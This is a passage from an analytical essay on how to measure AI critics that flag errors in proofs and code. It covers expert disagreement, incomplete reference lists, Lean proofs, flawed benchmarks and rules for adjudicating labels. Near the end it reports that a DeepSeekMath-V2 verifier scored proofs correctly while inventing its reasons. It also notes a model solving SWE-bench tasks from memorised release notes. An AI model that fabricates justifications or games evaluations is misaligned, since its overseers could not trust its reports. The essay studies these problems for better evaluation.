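Research on mathematicians supports both explanations. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, which suggests that the two groups had different standards. But those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, as one would expect if some of those who accepted it had overlooked a flaw, because it is easier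 to be sure of a flaw one has found than of the absence of any.

The results of *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* are harder to explain as mistakes. Nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, and their evaluations of the same argument depended on whether the researchers attributed it to a mathematician or a student. The reason may be that mathematicians leave out steps they think their intended audience doesn't need, as *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) notes. A reader may trust a colleague to know how to fill in missing steps but expect a student to write them out.

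For ordinary proofs, these differences may not matter much. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. Dekoninck and colleagues also traced most of the remaining disagreements about competition proofs to overlooked errors. Experts probably have more room for legitimate disagreement about flagged errors than about whole proofs, because a critic may report gaps so small that nobody would reject the proof because of them.

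*Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) gives differences in mathematicians' competence as a third cause of disagreement, which fits neither view neatly. Such a difference arose in *IMProofBench* when a grader didn't know a cited result. These cases have a right answer, but asking more non-specialists may not reveal it.

The two views imply different limits on measured accuracy, even for the same rate of expert agreement. Suppose two experts chosen at random agree on 87.5% of flagged errors. If experts are equally accurate and disagree only because they make independent mistakes, each is right about 93% of the time.

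Now suppose instead that half of all experts are strict and half are lenient. They apply their own standards perfectly, but the two groups disagree about a quarter of the flagged errors. Two experts from the same group always agree and two from different groups agree 75% of the time, so the average is again 87.5%. The best score that any critic could expect is very different:

| Gold labels come from | Independent mistakes | Two standards |
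|---|---|---|
| One expert chosen at random | 93% | 87.5% |
| A majority of three experts chosen at random | 99% | 87.5% |
| One expert whose standard the critic knows | 93% | 100% |

When experts are evenly split between a strict and a lenient standard, half of them will disagree with whatever the critic says about a disputed error. A majority vote doesn't help, because chance decides whether strict or lenient experts make up the majority. Telling the critic which standard to use removes this ceiling on its measured accuracy, but it doesn't fix experts' mistakes. Real panels probably have both problems, so neither column will be exactly right.

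*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) argues that ambiguity causes much of the disagreement between annotators. Five subject experts classified 20 political texts from each of two studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where 13 language models agreed most, but 60% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed most, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

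The experts were classifying political texts rather than judging critiques, and the researchers deliberately chose texts from the two extremes. The fall also fits either view, because a difficult text can cause mistakes or allow two readings. If the pattern holds for critiques, disagreement between models could show which flagged errors experts will dispute, but not why.

Changing the instructions is a better way to find the cause of disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one classification task, and alpha among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This suggests that the original rules were unclear. But the coders were the researchers, who had already classified the same texts under the old rules, so practice may explain part of the rise. A stronger test for critiques would be to have experts judge the same flagged errors, with each expert randomly assigned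 the old or the new instructions.

Some items may remain ambiguous even under good instructions. For these, Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, first counting all the ambiguous items as errors and then counting none of them. Suppose a critic flags 100 items, of which 70 are clearly errors, 10 are clearly not, and 20 depend on what counts as an error. Its precision is then between 70% and 90%. Deciding what counts as an error would narrow this range, but asking more experts would not. The range also depends on identifying the ambiguous items correctly, and it will be too narrow if the researchers mistake an ambiguous item for a clear one.

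## When can tests, known fixes or formal proofs replace expert judgement?

Tests, known fixes and formal proofs can replace an expert when they check the exact claim a critic made. A test can confirm that the previous section's `average` function skips the first reading, but no test can show whether the function has to handle an empty list, so an expert has to judge that claim.

### Five kinds of evidence

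| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberately inserted bug | Whether the critic found that bug | Whether its other complaints are real |
| A defect that someone later fixed | Whether the critic found that defect | Whether its other complaints are real |
| A failing test | How the program behaves | Whether the task required something else |
| A machine-checked proof | Whether a formal statement is true | Whether the written proof has a gap |
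| An admission by the author | Whether the author accepts the error | Errors the author disputes or ignores |

A person who inserts a bug knows where it is and what it should break, which is why OpenAI's contractors agreed fairly well about whether CriticGPT had caught an inserted bug. The inserted change still needs to be checked, because it may not break anything. For example, changing `n < 10` to `n <= 9` has no effect if `n` is always a whole number, so a critic that doesn't flag the change is correct.

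Defects that developers later fixed, like the known bugs in CR-Bench-v2, are more realistic than defects invented for a test. However, a fix often changes more than the faulty code. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested CREED, a tool that uses a language model to report security flaws in single functions. They took functions that developers had changed to fix published vulnerabilities and used automatic filters to pick out the faulty ones. They then read 60 of these and found that 10 didn't contain the flaw. Some had merely changed in the same fix, and others called the faulty function. A critic that correctly approved one of those 10 would have been marked as missing a vulnerability.

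A fix also provides reports known to be false, which experts can't easily supply. If the repair works, a critic that reports the same flaw in the repaired code is wrong. CREED found 39 of 50 known vulnerabilities but still reported six of them after the fix, so those six reports may not have depended on the flaw.

Tests are better at confirming errors than at ruling them out. The faulty `average` function passes a test with the readings 0 and 20, because skipping a reading of 0 doesn't change the total. A critic's complaint about the function is still correct, however many such tests the function passes.

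### Matching a report to a known flaw

One function in Liu and Böhme's study signs users in to a website. It gives the same error message for an unknown account and a wrong password, to hide which accounts exist. But it scrambles the password, which is slow, only if the account exists, so an attacker can tell which accounts are real by timing the replies.

The public record of this vulnerability includes a description, the developers' explanation of their fix, and the changed code. To decide whether a critic found the vulnerability, a person checks whether the critic's explanation gives the same cause and conditions as the one in the record. Two doctoral students in security did this for 50 reports drawn at random from CREED and four other tools. They worked independently, without seeing a model judge's verdicts, and agreed on all 50. With only 50 reports, the true agreement rate could still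 be as low as about 93%.

The model judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the students on 48 of the 50 reports, or 96%. This is close to the 96.7% agreement between a model and experts on a similar matching task in AdvancedMathBench. In both of its mistakes, GPT-5.4 rejected a match, and matches were a small minority. If the sample resembled the whole study, the judge accepted about seven reports and wrongly rejected two more, so it may have missed more than a fifth of the matches.

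According to Liu and Böhme, the judge's mistakes account for two of the 11 vulnerabilities that CREED appeared to miss. Counting these two as found would raise CREED's recall from 78% to 82%. They had manually checked every match the judge accepted, but not every one it rejected.

As with CriticGPT's reference bugs, matching a report to a recorded flaw is easier than deciding whether an unlisted error is real, because the record already explains the flaw. A reviewer judging an unlisted error has no second explanation to compare with the report, and whether the error is real may depend on code that the report never mentions.

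Liu and Böhme faced this harder task when they examined CREED's first report on each of the 50 functions. Of these 50 reports, 23 matched the known vulnerability, 14 described other real vulnerabilities, and 13 were false alarms. In ten of the false alarms, CREED was right about what could go wrong inside the function, but code elsewhere prevented it. A reviewer who read only the function could have accepted all ten, which would have raised the measured precision from 74% to 94%.

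Liu and Böhme judged the unlisted reports themselves and give no agreement rate for them, so the two students' perfect agreement doesn't cover these verdicts. Developers have patched 11 of the 14 other vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that those 11 were real. Only the researchers' judgement supports the remaining three, and without those three the precision would be 68%.

### What an incomplete reference costs

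If Liu and Böhme had counted only matches, the precision of those first reports would have been 46% instead of 74%. Treating every unlisted report as false penalises a critic for finding something new, as it does with the human-written lists of errors discussed earlier.

Suppose critic A flags ten errors in a program. Four are in the reference, three are real but unlisted, and three are false. Critic B flags the same four listed errors and two false ones.

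| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the reference | 4 | 4 |
| Real but unlisted errors | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms | 3 | 2 |
| Precision against the reference | 40% | 67% |
| True precision | 70% | 67% |

Critic B scores far better against the reference, even though A found everything B found plus three more real errors, and has slightly higher true precision. Their measured recall is the same because both found the same four listed errors. A developer who used these scores to choose or train a critic would favour the one that doesn't report real errors missing from the reference.

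The reference can establish only that A's precision is between 40% and 100%. To narrow that range, experts have to judge the six unlisted reports, but they can skip the four that match the reference. Without a reference, they have to judge every report, as they did with the 316 reported mistakes in *To Err Is Human*.

Liu and Böhme partly address the problem by using a different measure for the full output. They divide the number of reports by the number of known vulnerabilities found, which for CREED gives 310 / 39, or about eight reports per vulnerability. They call this a worst case for the person reading the reports, because it treats every report that doesn't match a known vulnerability as a waste of time. This is a reasonable way to use an incomplete reference, as long as nobody converts the result into a precision of 13%.

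### What a formal proof leaves open

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This settles a complaint that a particular statement is false. If Lean accepts a proof of the statement, the critic is wrong, and if it accepts a disproof, the critic is right. (Lean itself surely has bugs, but they should very rarely let a false proof through.)

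Lean is less helpful when a critic says that a true statement lacks justification. For example, the earlier proof by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 never checks the case n = 1. Lean can verify the formula, but the critic objected to the proof, and an expert still has to decide whether the gap matters. Translating the proof into Lean step by step would expose the missing case, but the translator would have to add that case before Lean could accept the proof. The accepted proof would then be more complete than the one the critic read.

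The formal statement may also differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproven claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when writing it in Lean, the computer would accept 2 as a counterexample, which would disprove the statement as written but not Goldbach's conjecture.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that, in practice, someone still has to check the formal statement of a problem even when Lean removes the need for an expert to check the proof. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, assembled 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which AI systems must prove or disprove in Lean. Formal statements already existed for 50 of them, and Epoch had an AI write the other 18. These passed an initial review, but Epoch says its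 staff aren't Lean experts and errors may remain, so it is looking for experts to check them.

Formal proof can also take a great deal of work. An OpenAI model resolved another of Erdős's problems with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that length came from a deep theorem that the original proof could cite but that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Checking one disputed step may take far less work, but if the step relies on a theorem like this, asking an expert will usually be easier.

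### Separating the search for errors from the check

Most proofs have neither a Lean version nor a list of known errors. OSVerify, the system described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026), uses a language model to reduce how many of these proofs experts have to read. It aims to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting very few valid ones.

OSVerify separates finding errors from judging them. A proposer looks for errors in the whole solution, then splits it into smaller parts and searches each of those. This catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. A validator then takes one proposed error at a time, along with the problem and the full solution, and gives it one of three labels:

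- not real, if the error doesn't exist;
- minor, if it exists but isn't a reason to reject the solution;
- substantial, if it is a reason to reject the solution.

The system runs the validator 16 times on each proposed error and counts the votes for "substantial". A solution's score is the highest count among its proposed errors, because one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof.

Each benchmark's written rules set the boundary between minor and substantial errors. In Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to olympiad-style problems, omitting a nontrivial argument that the proof needs is a substantial error. In FirstProof-Eval, which contains research-level problems, the same omission can be minor if the solution outlines a coherent route, because the rules accept an expert's sketch. A validator would therefore have to label the same gap differently on the two benchmarks, and both labels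 could be correct.

The paper uses FirstProof-Eval to argue that judging a specific error is easier than judging a whole solution. It measures this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when scoring whole solutions and 0.90 when scoring proposed errors.

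The improvement is uncertain because the two figures rank different things against different labels. The figure for whole solutions is based on 59 that humans had labelled invalid and 35 they had labelled valid. The figure for proposed errors, 0.90, counts an error as bad if another model, GPT-6 Astra, had judged it substantial, so it measures how well one model's verdicts predict another's. It will be too high if the two models share mistakes, just as a critic can score too well by sharing its labellers' mistakes.

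Comparing methods on the same solutions with the same human labels gives better evidence. When the researchers allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the valid FirstProof-Eval solutions, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the invalid ones, while voting 16 times on each whole solution rejected 35.9%. However, with 35 valid solutions, the 5% limit allows just one wrong rejection, and the researchers chose the cut-off using the same solutions they scored.

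They also ran a stricter test on solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, using 100 separate valid solutions to set the cut-off. With the same 5% target, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none of them. This supports the idea that separating the two tasks helps, but it doesn't show how often the validator is right about individual errors, because a solution can deserve rejection for a reason other than the one OSVerify found.

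When the researchers trained the validator, they knew which solutions were invalid, but a complaint about an invalid solution can still be wrong. They had a model check each complaint against a reference solution or grading guide, and kept it as a positive example only if the model rated it substantial in at least three of five checks. Without this step, the trained system rejected 84.8% of invalid Putnam solutions instead of 89.6%. The losses on the other two benchmarks were smaller.

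### What authors and experts confirmed

An author's admission is persuasive because few people want to admit a mistake in their own work. The author also knows what a confusing sentence was supposed to mean, while an outside expert has to guess. A denial is weaker evidence, since the author may be defending the work or may not understand the objection, and silence is weaker still.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes SPOT, a benchmark that draws on authors' admissions of error. It contains 91 errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction and cross-checked with the papers' authors. These are probably among the most reliable labels available for errors in scientific papers. But the benchmark over-represents errors that authors could not defend, so a critic's score on it is weak evidence of how well the critic handles smaller or more debatable ones.

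OSVerify's results on research papers are impressive but harder to interpret. Now running on stronger models, the system reviewed 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. According to the paper, "human experts" confirmed these mistakes, but it doesn't specify whether they included the preprints' authors. The main conclusions still held after revision, so the preprints were faulty write-ups of true results. A formal proof of those results would not have revealed the mistakes.

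Authors did respond in other cases. After OSVerify reported mistakes, some revised papers that they had submitted to leading journals or already published there. The abstract describes errors in published papers as confirmed by the original authors. A revision on its own is weaker evidence than an explicit admission, because an author may reword a correct passage just to keep readers from misreading it as OSVerify did.

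OSVerify also found a mistake in an earlier version of a number theory paper that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed. The confirmation of this mistake isn't fully independent, because Shurui Liu is an author of both the number theory paper and the OSVerify paper.

The paper doesn't report how many errors OSVerify flagged in any of the preprints or how many were never confirmed. "All 11 preprints" counts the preprints with at least one real error, so it is compatible with almost any precision. OSVerify's precision would be 5% if it flagged 20 errors in each preprint and experts confirmed one, but 100% if it flagged two and experts confirmed both. To show the actual precision, the researchers would have to publish every flagged error and its outcome, including errors that experts rejected or never examined.

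### References that contain errors

SWE-bench Verified was meant to test programming ability objectively. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a real problem in an open-source project, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Three software engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task is to produce diagrams that show type information, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function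 another name will fail.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't request. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three separate problems, but the task description covered only one. A critic that approved a correct fix for that problem would be marked wrong if the tests supplied the gold label.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of all 500, and there may be more among the 362 unaudited tasks.

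Passing a test can also be misleading, because a model may rely on what it remembers from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them shows that it remembered the project's release notes. A critic could likewise identify a famous bug by remembering the fix. Liu and Böhme reduced this risk by using vulnerabilities disclosed after the tested model's training cut-off.

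OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249.

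The engineers and the agents chose overlapping fault categories in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, engineers chose this as the main fault more often than any other, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Experts can therefore disagree about whether a test is adequate, just as they disagree about whether a flagged error is real.

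The LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the full benchmark, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's figure of 30% for broken tasks, since a task whose tests check too little is broken but still solvable.

Mathematical answer keys can be just as unreliable. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath, and a program checks the final answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flagged errors were real. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 12 update, which followed a human review, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

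Labels that experts made specifically to test critics can also be wrong. Experts labelled every step of Hard2Verify's 200 solutions and originally marked no errors in 42 of them. The OSVerify researchers re-examined the set and relabelled five of the 42 as invalid, and a human expert independently confirmed the changes.

One of those five solutions concerns a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. It includes the claim that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. A drawing of one wide rectangle on top of two squares refutes this, because the cut between the squares stops at the wide rectangle and no three rectangles share a corner. Under the original label, a critic that pointed out this mistake would have been marked wrong.

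## How should conflicting expert verdicts be turned into gold labels?

Experts have to supply the gold label when no test, known fix or formal proof can settle whether a flagged error is real. If they disagree, researchers need some form of adjudication, which is any procedure that turns conflicting verdicts into one label. The choice of procedure can change a critic's score even if no expert changes their mind.

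Suppose three experts judge 100 errors that a critic flagged. All three accept 60 of them, exactly two accept another 15, only one accepts another 15, and none accept the last 10.

| Rule for turning verdicts into labels | Critic's measured precision |
|---|---|
| Real only if all three accept it | 60% |
| Real if at least two accept it | 75% |
| Discard every item on which they disagree | 86% |
| Real if anyone accepts it | 90% |

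The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. For example, a vote can correct one expert's carelessness, but it can't settle how serious an error must be to count.

### Majority vote

A majority vote works best when experts are about equally good and make independent mistakes. Three such experts, each right 85% of the time, produce labels that are right 94% of the time, as calculated earlier. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers label data, points out that majority voting assumes equal reliability and random errors.

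Majority voting fails when the minority knows something the majority doesn't. Suppose a critic correctly reports that a proof applies a theorem outside its conditions. An expert who works with the theorem accepts the report, but two capable mathematicians from other fields reject it. The majority label is then wrong, and the critic gets no credit for the report.

Researchers can also require more or fewer votes. Suppose each expert accepts 90% of real errors and 20% of false ones, independently of the others:

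| Votes required out of three | Real errors accepted | False errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| Two | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Three | 72.9% | 0.8% |

Requiring only one vote is a good way to collect candidates for a closer check because it loses almost nothing, but it is a poor way to measure precision because it accepts nearly half of the false reports. AI panels face a similar trade-off. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), pooling every claim from a panel of leading models gave higher recall than having the panel deliberate to a consensus (88.4% versus 87.1%), but lower precision.

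### Adding experts until enough agree

ProcessBench started with three annotators and added a fourth and then a fifth, as needed, until three agreed. When experts give only yes-or-no verdicts, at least three out of five must agree, and the label is always the one that a majority of all five would have chosen. If each expert is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the labels are right about 97% of the time, and each takes about 3.5 verdicts on average instead of five.

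When there are more than two possible answers, adding experts also gives a tempting wrong answer more chances to become the gold label. Suppose 30% of experts notice a subtle gap in step 3 of a proof, while 50% overlook it and blame step 6, which looks odd but is valid. The more experts the researchers add, the more likely it is that three of them will name step 6.

The final label also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A flagged error that experts accepted by three votes to two looks the same in the dataset as one they accepted unanimously, unless the researchers publish the votes.

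### Discarding disputed items

Discarding disputed items leaves labels that experts can defend. This is useful for a quick test of whether a critic can catch clear errors, but the score then covers only the items experts agree on.

Suppose experts agree on 70% of items and disagree on 30%. A critic is right about 95% of the undisputed items and 60% of the disputed ones, so its accuracy is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 84.5%.

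A benchmark that discards the disputed items reports 95%. This is roughly the share that ProcessBench discarded, so the example isn't extreme.

If nobody resolves the disputed items, the critic could be wrong about all of them or right about all of them, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%. That range is wide, but the reported 95% is more than ten points too high.

Discarding disputed items can also rank critics in the wrong order. Suppose a second critic is right about 93% of undisputed items and 80% of disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is 89.1%, compared with 84.5% for the first critic, but it scores two points lower on the benchmark, which includes only undisputed items.

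A critic's score can also be far too low. Cecil and Freedman (2026) found this in *Beyond Majority Vote*, a study of chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked the answers section by section for factual errors. They disagreed about 402 of the 1,741 sections that at least two people checked. They agreed on the other 1,339 and marked only six of those as containing an error.

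Cecil and Freedman then scored GPT-5 as an error detector. Against the 1,339 undisputed labels, it found five of the six errors, but its precision was only 2%. After medical experts reviewed the disputed sections and those that only GPT-5 had flagged, its precision was 90%. The experts judged that most of its apparent false alarms were errors that everyone had missed the first time. They had read GPT-5's comments, which may have swayed them, but 2% would be a fair estimate only if this explained nearly all of their verdicts.

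Discarding disputed items is especially risky when evaluating AI critics, because experts can miss errors. If one careful expert catches an error that the others miss, researchers discard the item as disputed, but if every expert misses it, they keep the item with the wrong label.

### Discussion until the experts agree

Experts who discuss a disagreement can correct simple oversights by showing each other what they missed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes how researchers organised such discussions for ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written competition proofs with scores from 0 to 7.

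For ProofBench, two experts first practised on 108 solutions and settled how to apply the marking schemes. Two experts then independently graded about 41% of the proofs. If their scores differed by more than one point, they explained their scores to each other and had to agree on whether the proof was incorrect (0), made partial progress (1 to 3), was nearly complete (4 to 6) or was fully correct (7).

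These categories focus the discussion on the differences that matter most, but the rule for when to hold one is less well chosen. It requires a discussion for scores of 4 and 6, which both mean "nearly complete", but not for scores of 6 and 7, where only one expert considers the proof fully correct.

The experts' scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, so only about 22 proofs needed discussion. The remaining 59% of the dataset had a single grader. If those proofs were similar, a second expert would have differed by more than one point on about 32 of them. Nobody could discuss these disagreements, so they may harm the labels more than any mistakes made in the discussions.

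*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had annotators exchange written arguments instead. Three annotators looked for the first wrong step in AI-written solutions to science and logic problems, and gave a reason for each error they reported. When they disagreed, each saw the others' conflicting labels and reasons, and could either accept them or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their answers. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, either because all three annotators still gave different answers or because they found no error although the final answer was wrong.

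All three annotators reportedly agreed on 76.4% of the 3,595 remaining solutions, though this overall figure may be wrong, since the figures for the nine subject areas average about 81%. Sun and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the exchange produced high-quality labels. But if the figure describes agreement after the exchange, as their argument suggests, it is weak evidence of quality. Annotators had been shown each other's answers and asked to reconsider, so they could have agreed for good or bad reasons.

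### Does agreement after discussion show truth or deference?

Suppose two experts give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 100 flagged errors, so one of them is right each time. They discuss every case and always settle on the more senior expert's verdict, which raises agreement from 0% to 100%. If seniority has nothing to do with who is right about these cases, only about half of the final labels are correct, the same as if the experts had tossed a coin.

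Research on grant applications gives some reason to worry that discussion can lead reviewers to give up correct views. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers but did not make the final score more reliable. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, covers a funding round in which scientists, patients and other stakeholders appeared to agree more after discussion. Surveys and focus groups also identified a perceived "hierarchy" among these reviewers. Grant applications have no answer key, so neither source can show whether reviewers gave up correct views.

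The most useful evidence that discussion does more than make evaluators defer to each other comes from *FactPICO* (2024), in which evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical research. They still disagreed substantially about some questions after receiving clearer instructions, so the researchers had them discuss the documents they disagreed about most. The evaluators then independently judged 15 new documents and agreed significantly more on these than across all 75 documents that two people had judged. They hadn't discussed the new documents, so they couldn't have been deferring to a colleague's verdict on them. They had probably learned to apply the questions in the same way.

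Experts could agree on how to apply the questions and still be wrong. A direct test would use flagged errors with known answers and count how often discussion changes a wrong verdict to a right one, and how often it changes a right verdict to a wrong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues did something similar with AI judges.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges read a debate between two AI systems and chose which of two claims about science or technology was true. Some AI judges then deliberated in panels. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges with correct answers had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of diverse judges. This suggests caution about using deliberation to settle gold labels, though people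 may behave differently.

Among human judges, a weighted vote was the most accurate way to combine several verdicts. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. That gain includes whatever the judges learned from the debate, so it doesn't measure the benefit of voting alone.

Deliberation also helped AI reviewers in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), where groups of three assessed 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The groups' consensus ratings predicted the human reviewers' verdicts better than their pooled individual ratings did.

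Whether discussion improves a label probably depends on whether the experts can show each other evidence. An expert who thinks the earlier `average` function is correct can run `average([10, 20])`, see it return 10, and change their mind without relying on anyone's word. If the dispute is about whether a rounding error matters, there may be no test to run. Agreement then requires a compromise, a clearer rule, or one expert giving way.

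### Asking a senior expert

Researchers can instead have a more experienced person settle disagreements. In one stage of labelling for *SafeTutors* (2026), which tests AI tutors, three annotators labelled each item and the majority decided. A senior researcher stepped in only when all three gave different answers, which happened for only 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%).

A senior adjudicator helps most when the disputed items need expertise that the first annotators lack. Suppose two experts are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes. They disagree on about a quarter of items. If the adjudicator is no better than they are, the final labels are right 94% of the time, the same as a majority of three, because the adjudicator casts the deciding vote. An adjudicator who is right about 95% of the disputed items raises this to about 96%. About two thirds of the remaining mistakes are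 on items both experts got wrong, which never reach the adjudicator.

Adjudication fails when researchers treat the adjudicator's verdict as the truth. Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts independently review 114 of the sections in which an annotator or GPT-5 had suspected an error. Both experts reported an error in 90 sections and neither did in two, so they agreed 81% of the time. But if they had reported errors equally often and at random, they would have agreed about 80% of the time, so Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05.

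Like kappa, alpha can be low even for good experts when nearly every item belongs in one category. But these figures offer almost no evidence that the experts could recognise a false report, as an adjudicator of a critic's reports must. Cecil and Freedman report that the medical experts said in 12% of their judgements that they needed to do more research, so even a specialist's quick verdict may be little more than a first impression.

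*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a more careful process. A senior expert settles each disputed item, but the researchers also look for patterns in the disagreements and use them to revise the labelling instructions. They refer persistent disputes to a larger group and take a majority vote if its members can't agree. Revising the instructions is probably the most valuable step, because it can prevent similar disputes, whereas a ruling settles only one item.

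### Weighting experts by estimated skill

A majority vote counts a careful expert and a careless one equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each annotator is without knowing the right answers. For flagged errors with yes-or-no verdicts, it works like this:

1. Give each item a provisional label, such as the share of experts who called it real.
2. Treat these labels as correct and estimate how often each expert accepts real errors and rejects false ones.
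3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is real, giving more weight to the experts who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that expert A accepts 95% of real errors and rejects 95% of false ones, and that both rates are 70% for experts B and C. Suppose also that half of all flagged errors are real. B and C accept one flagged error, but A rejects it.

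If the report is real, the chance of these three verdicts is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245. If it is false, the chance is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0855. The probability that it is real is therefore

0.0245 / (0.0245 + 0.0855) ≈ 22%.

The method sides with A, although a majority vote would side with B and C.

*Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020) tested the method on annotators' judgments of whether sentences from online forums gave advice. The method's labels agreed with adjudicated expert labels more closely than majority labels did. But majority voting is often hard to beat, according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. The method's advantage over majority voting should be largest when annotators differ greatly in skill and each has judged many items, since a few verdicts aren't enough to estimate an annotator's reliability.

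The Dawid–Skene procedure typically fails by rating experts as accurate because they agree with the others. In Pereira and colleagues' study of 60 code-review comments, expert B was in the majority every time, probably because B's standard lay between those of A and C. If the procedure started from the majority labels, it would estimate B's error rate as zero, adopt all of B's verdicts, and stop. When several experts share a misconception, the procedure likewise gives a lower accuracy estimate to the one who got it right.

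### Keeping the spread of verdicts

Researchers can use the split between experts as the label instead of choosing one verdict. If four out of five experts accept a flagged error, researchers can record 80% and give a critic credit equal to the share of experts who agree with its verdict. On three items that experts accept by votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2, the highest possible scores are 100%, 80% and 60%. The average of these scores, 80%, is the measurement ceiling.

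Using the share of experts who gave each verdict as the gold label works well when experts disagree for defensible reasons, such as how much rigour a proof needs. The spread shows that the question is open, and a critic that expresses uncertainty can get credit for it. But the spread doesn't show whether experts applied different standards or some of them made a mistake. If one specialist recognises a misused theorem and four other experts miss it, the correct verdict gets a score of 20%.

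Small panels also misrepresent the spread of expert verdicts. If half of all experts would accept a complaint, a panel of three will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Recording the spread therefore requires more verdicts per item than most critic studies collect.

A simpler option is to keep disputed items and flag them. When two stages of labelling in *SafeTutors* gave conflicting results for 57 questions, a senior researcher removed 21 that had been badly generated and kept the other 36, flagging them as ambiguous. Anyone using the benchmark can then report results with and without the flagged items.

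### Letting models adjudicate

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaced human adjudication with models for part of the work. The team trained a verifier, an AI critic that lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

The researchers first rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, but it could correctly give a flawed proof a 0 while inventing the reason. They therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the verifier's score. The verifier then received its full reward only if both its score and its reasons were good.

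As proofs became harder to check, the researchers automated the labelling too:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier repeatedly checks each analysis that reports a problem. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no check process confirms any problem, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

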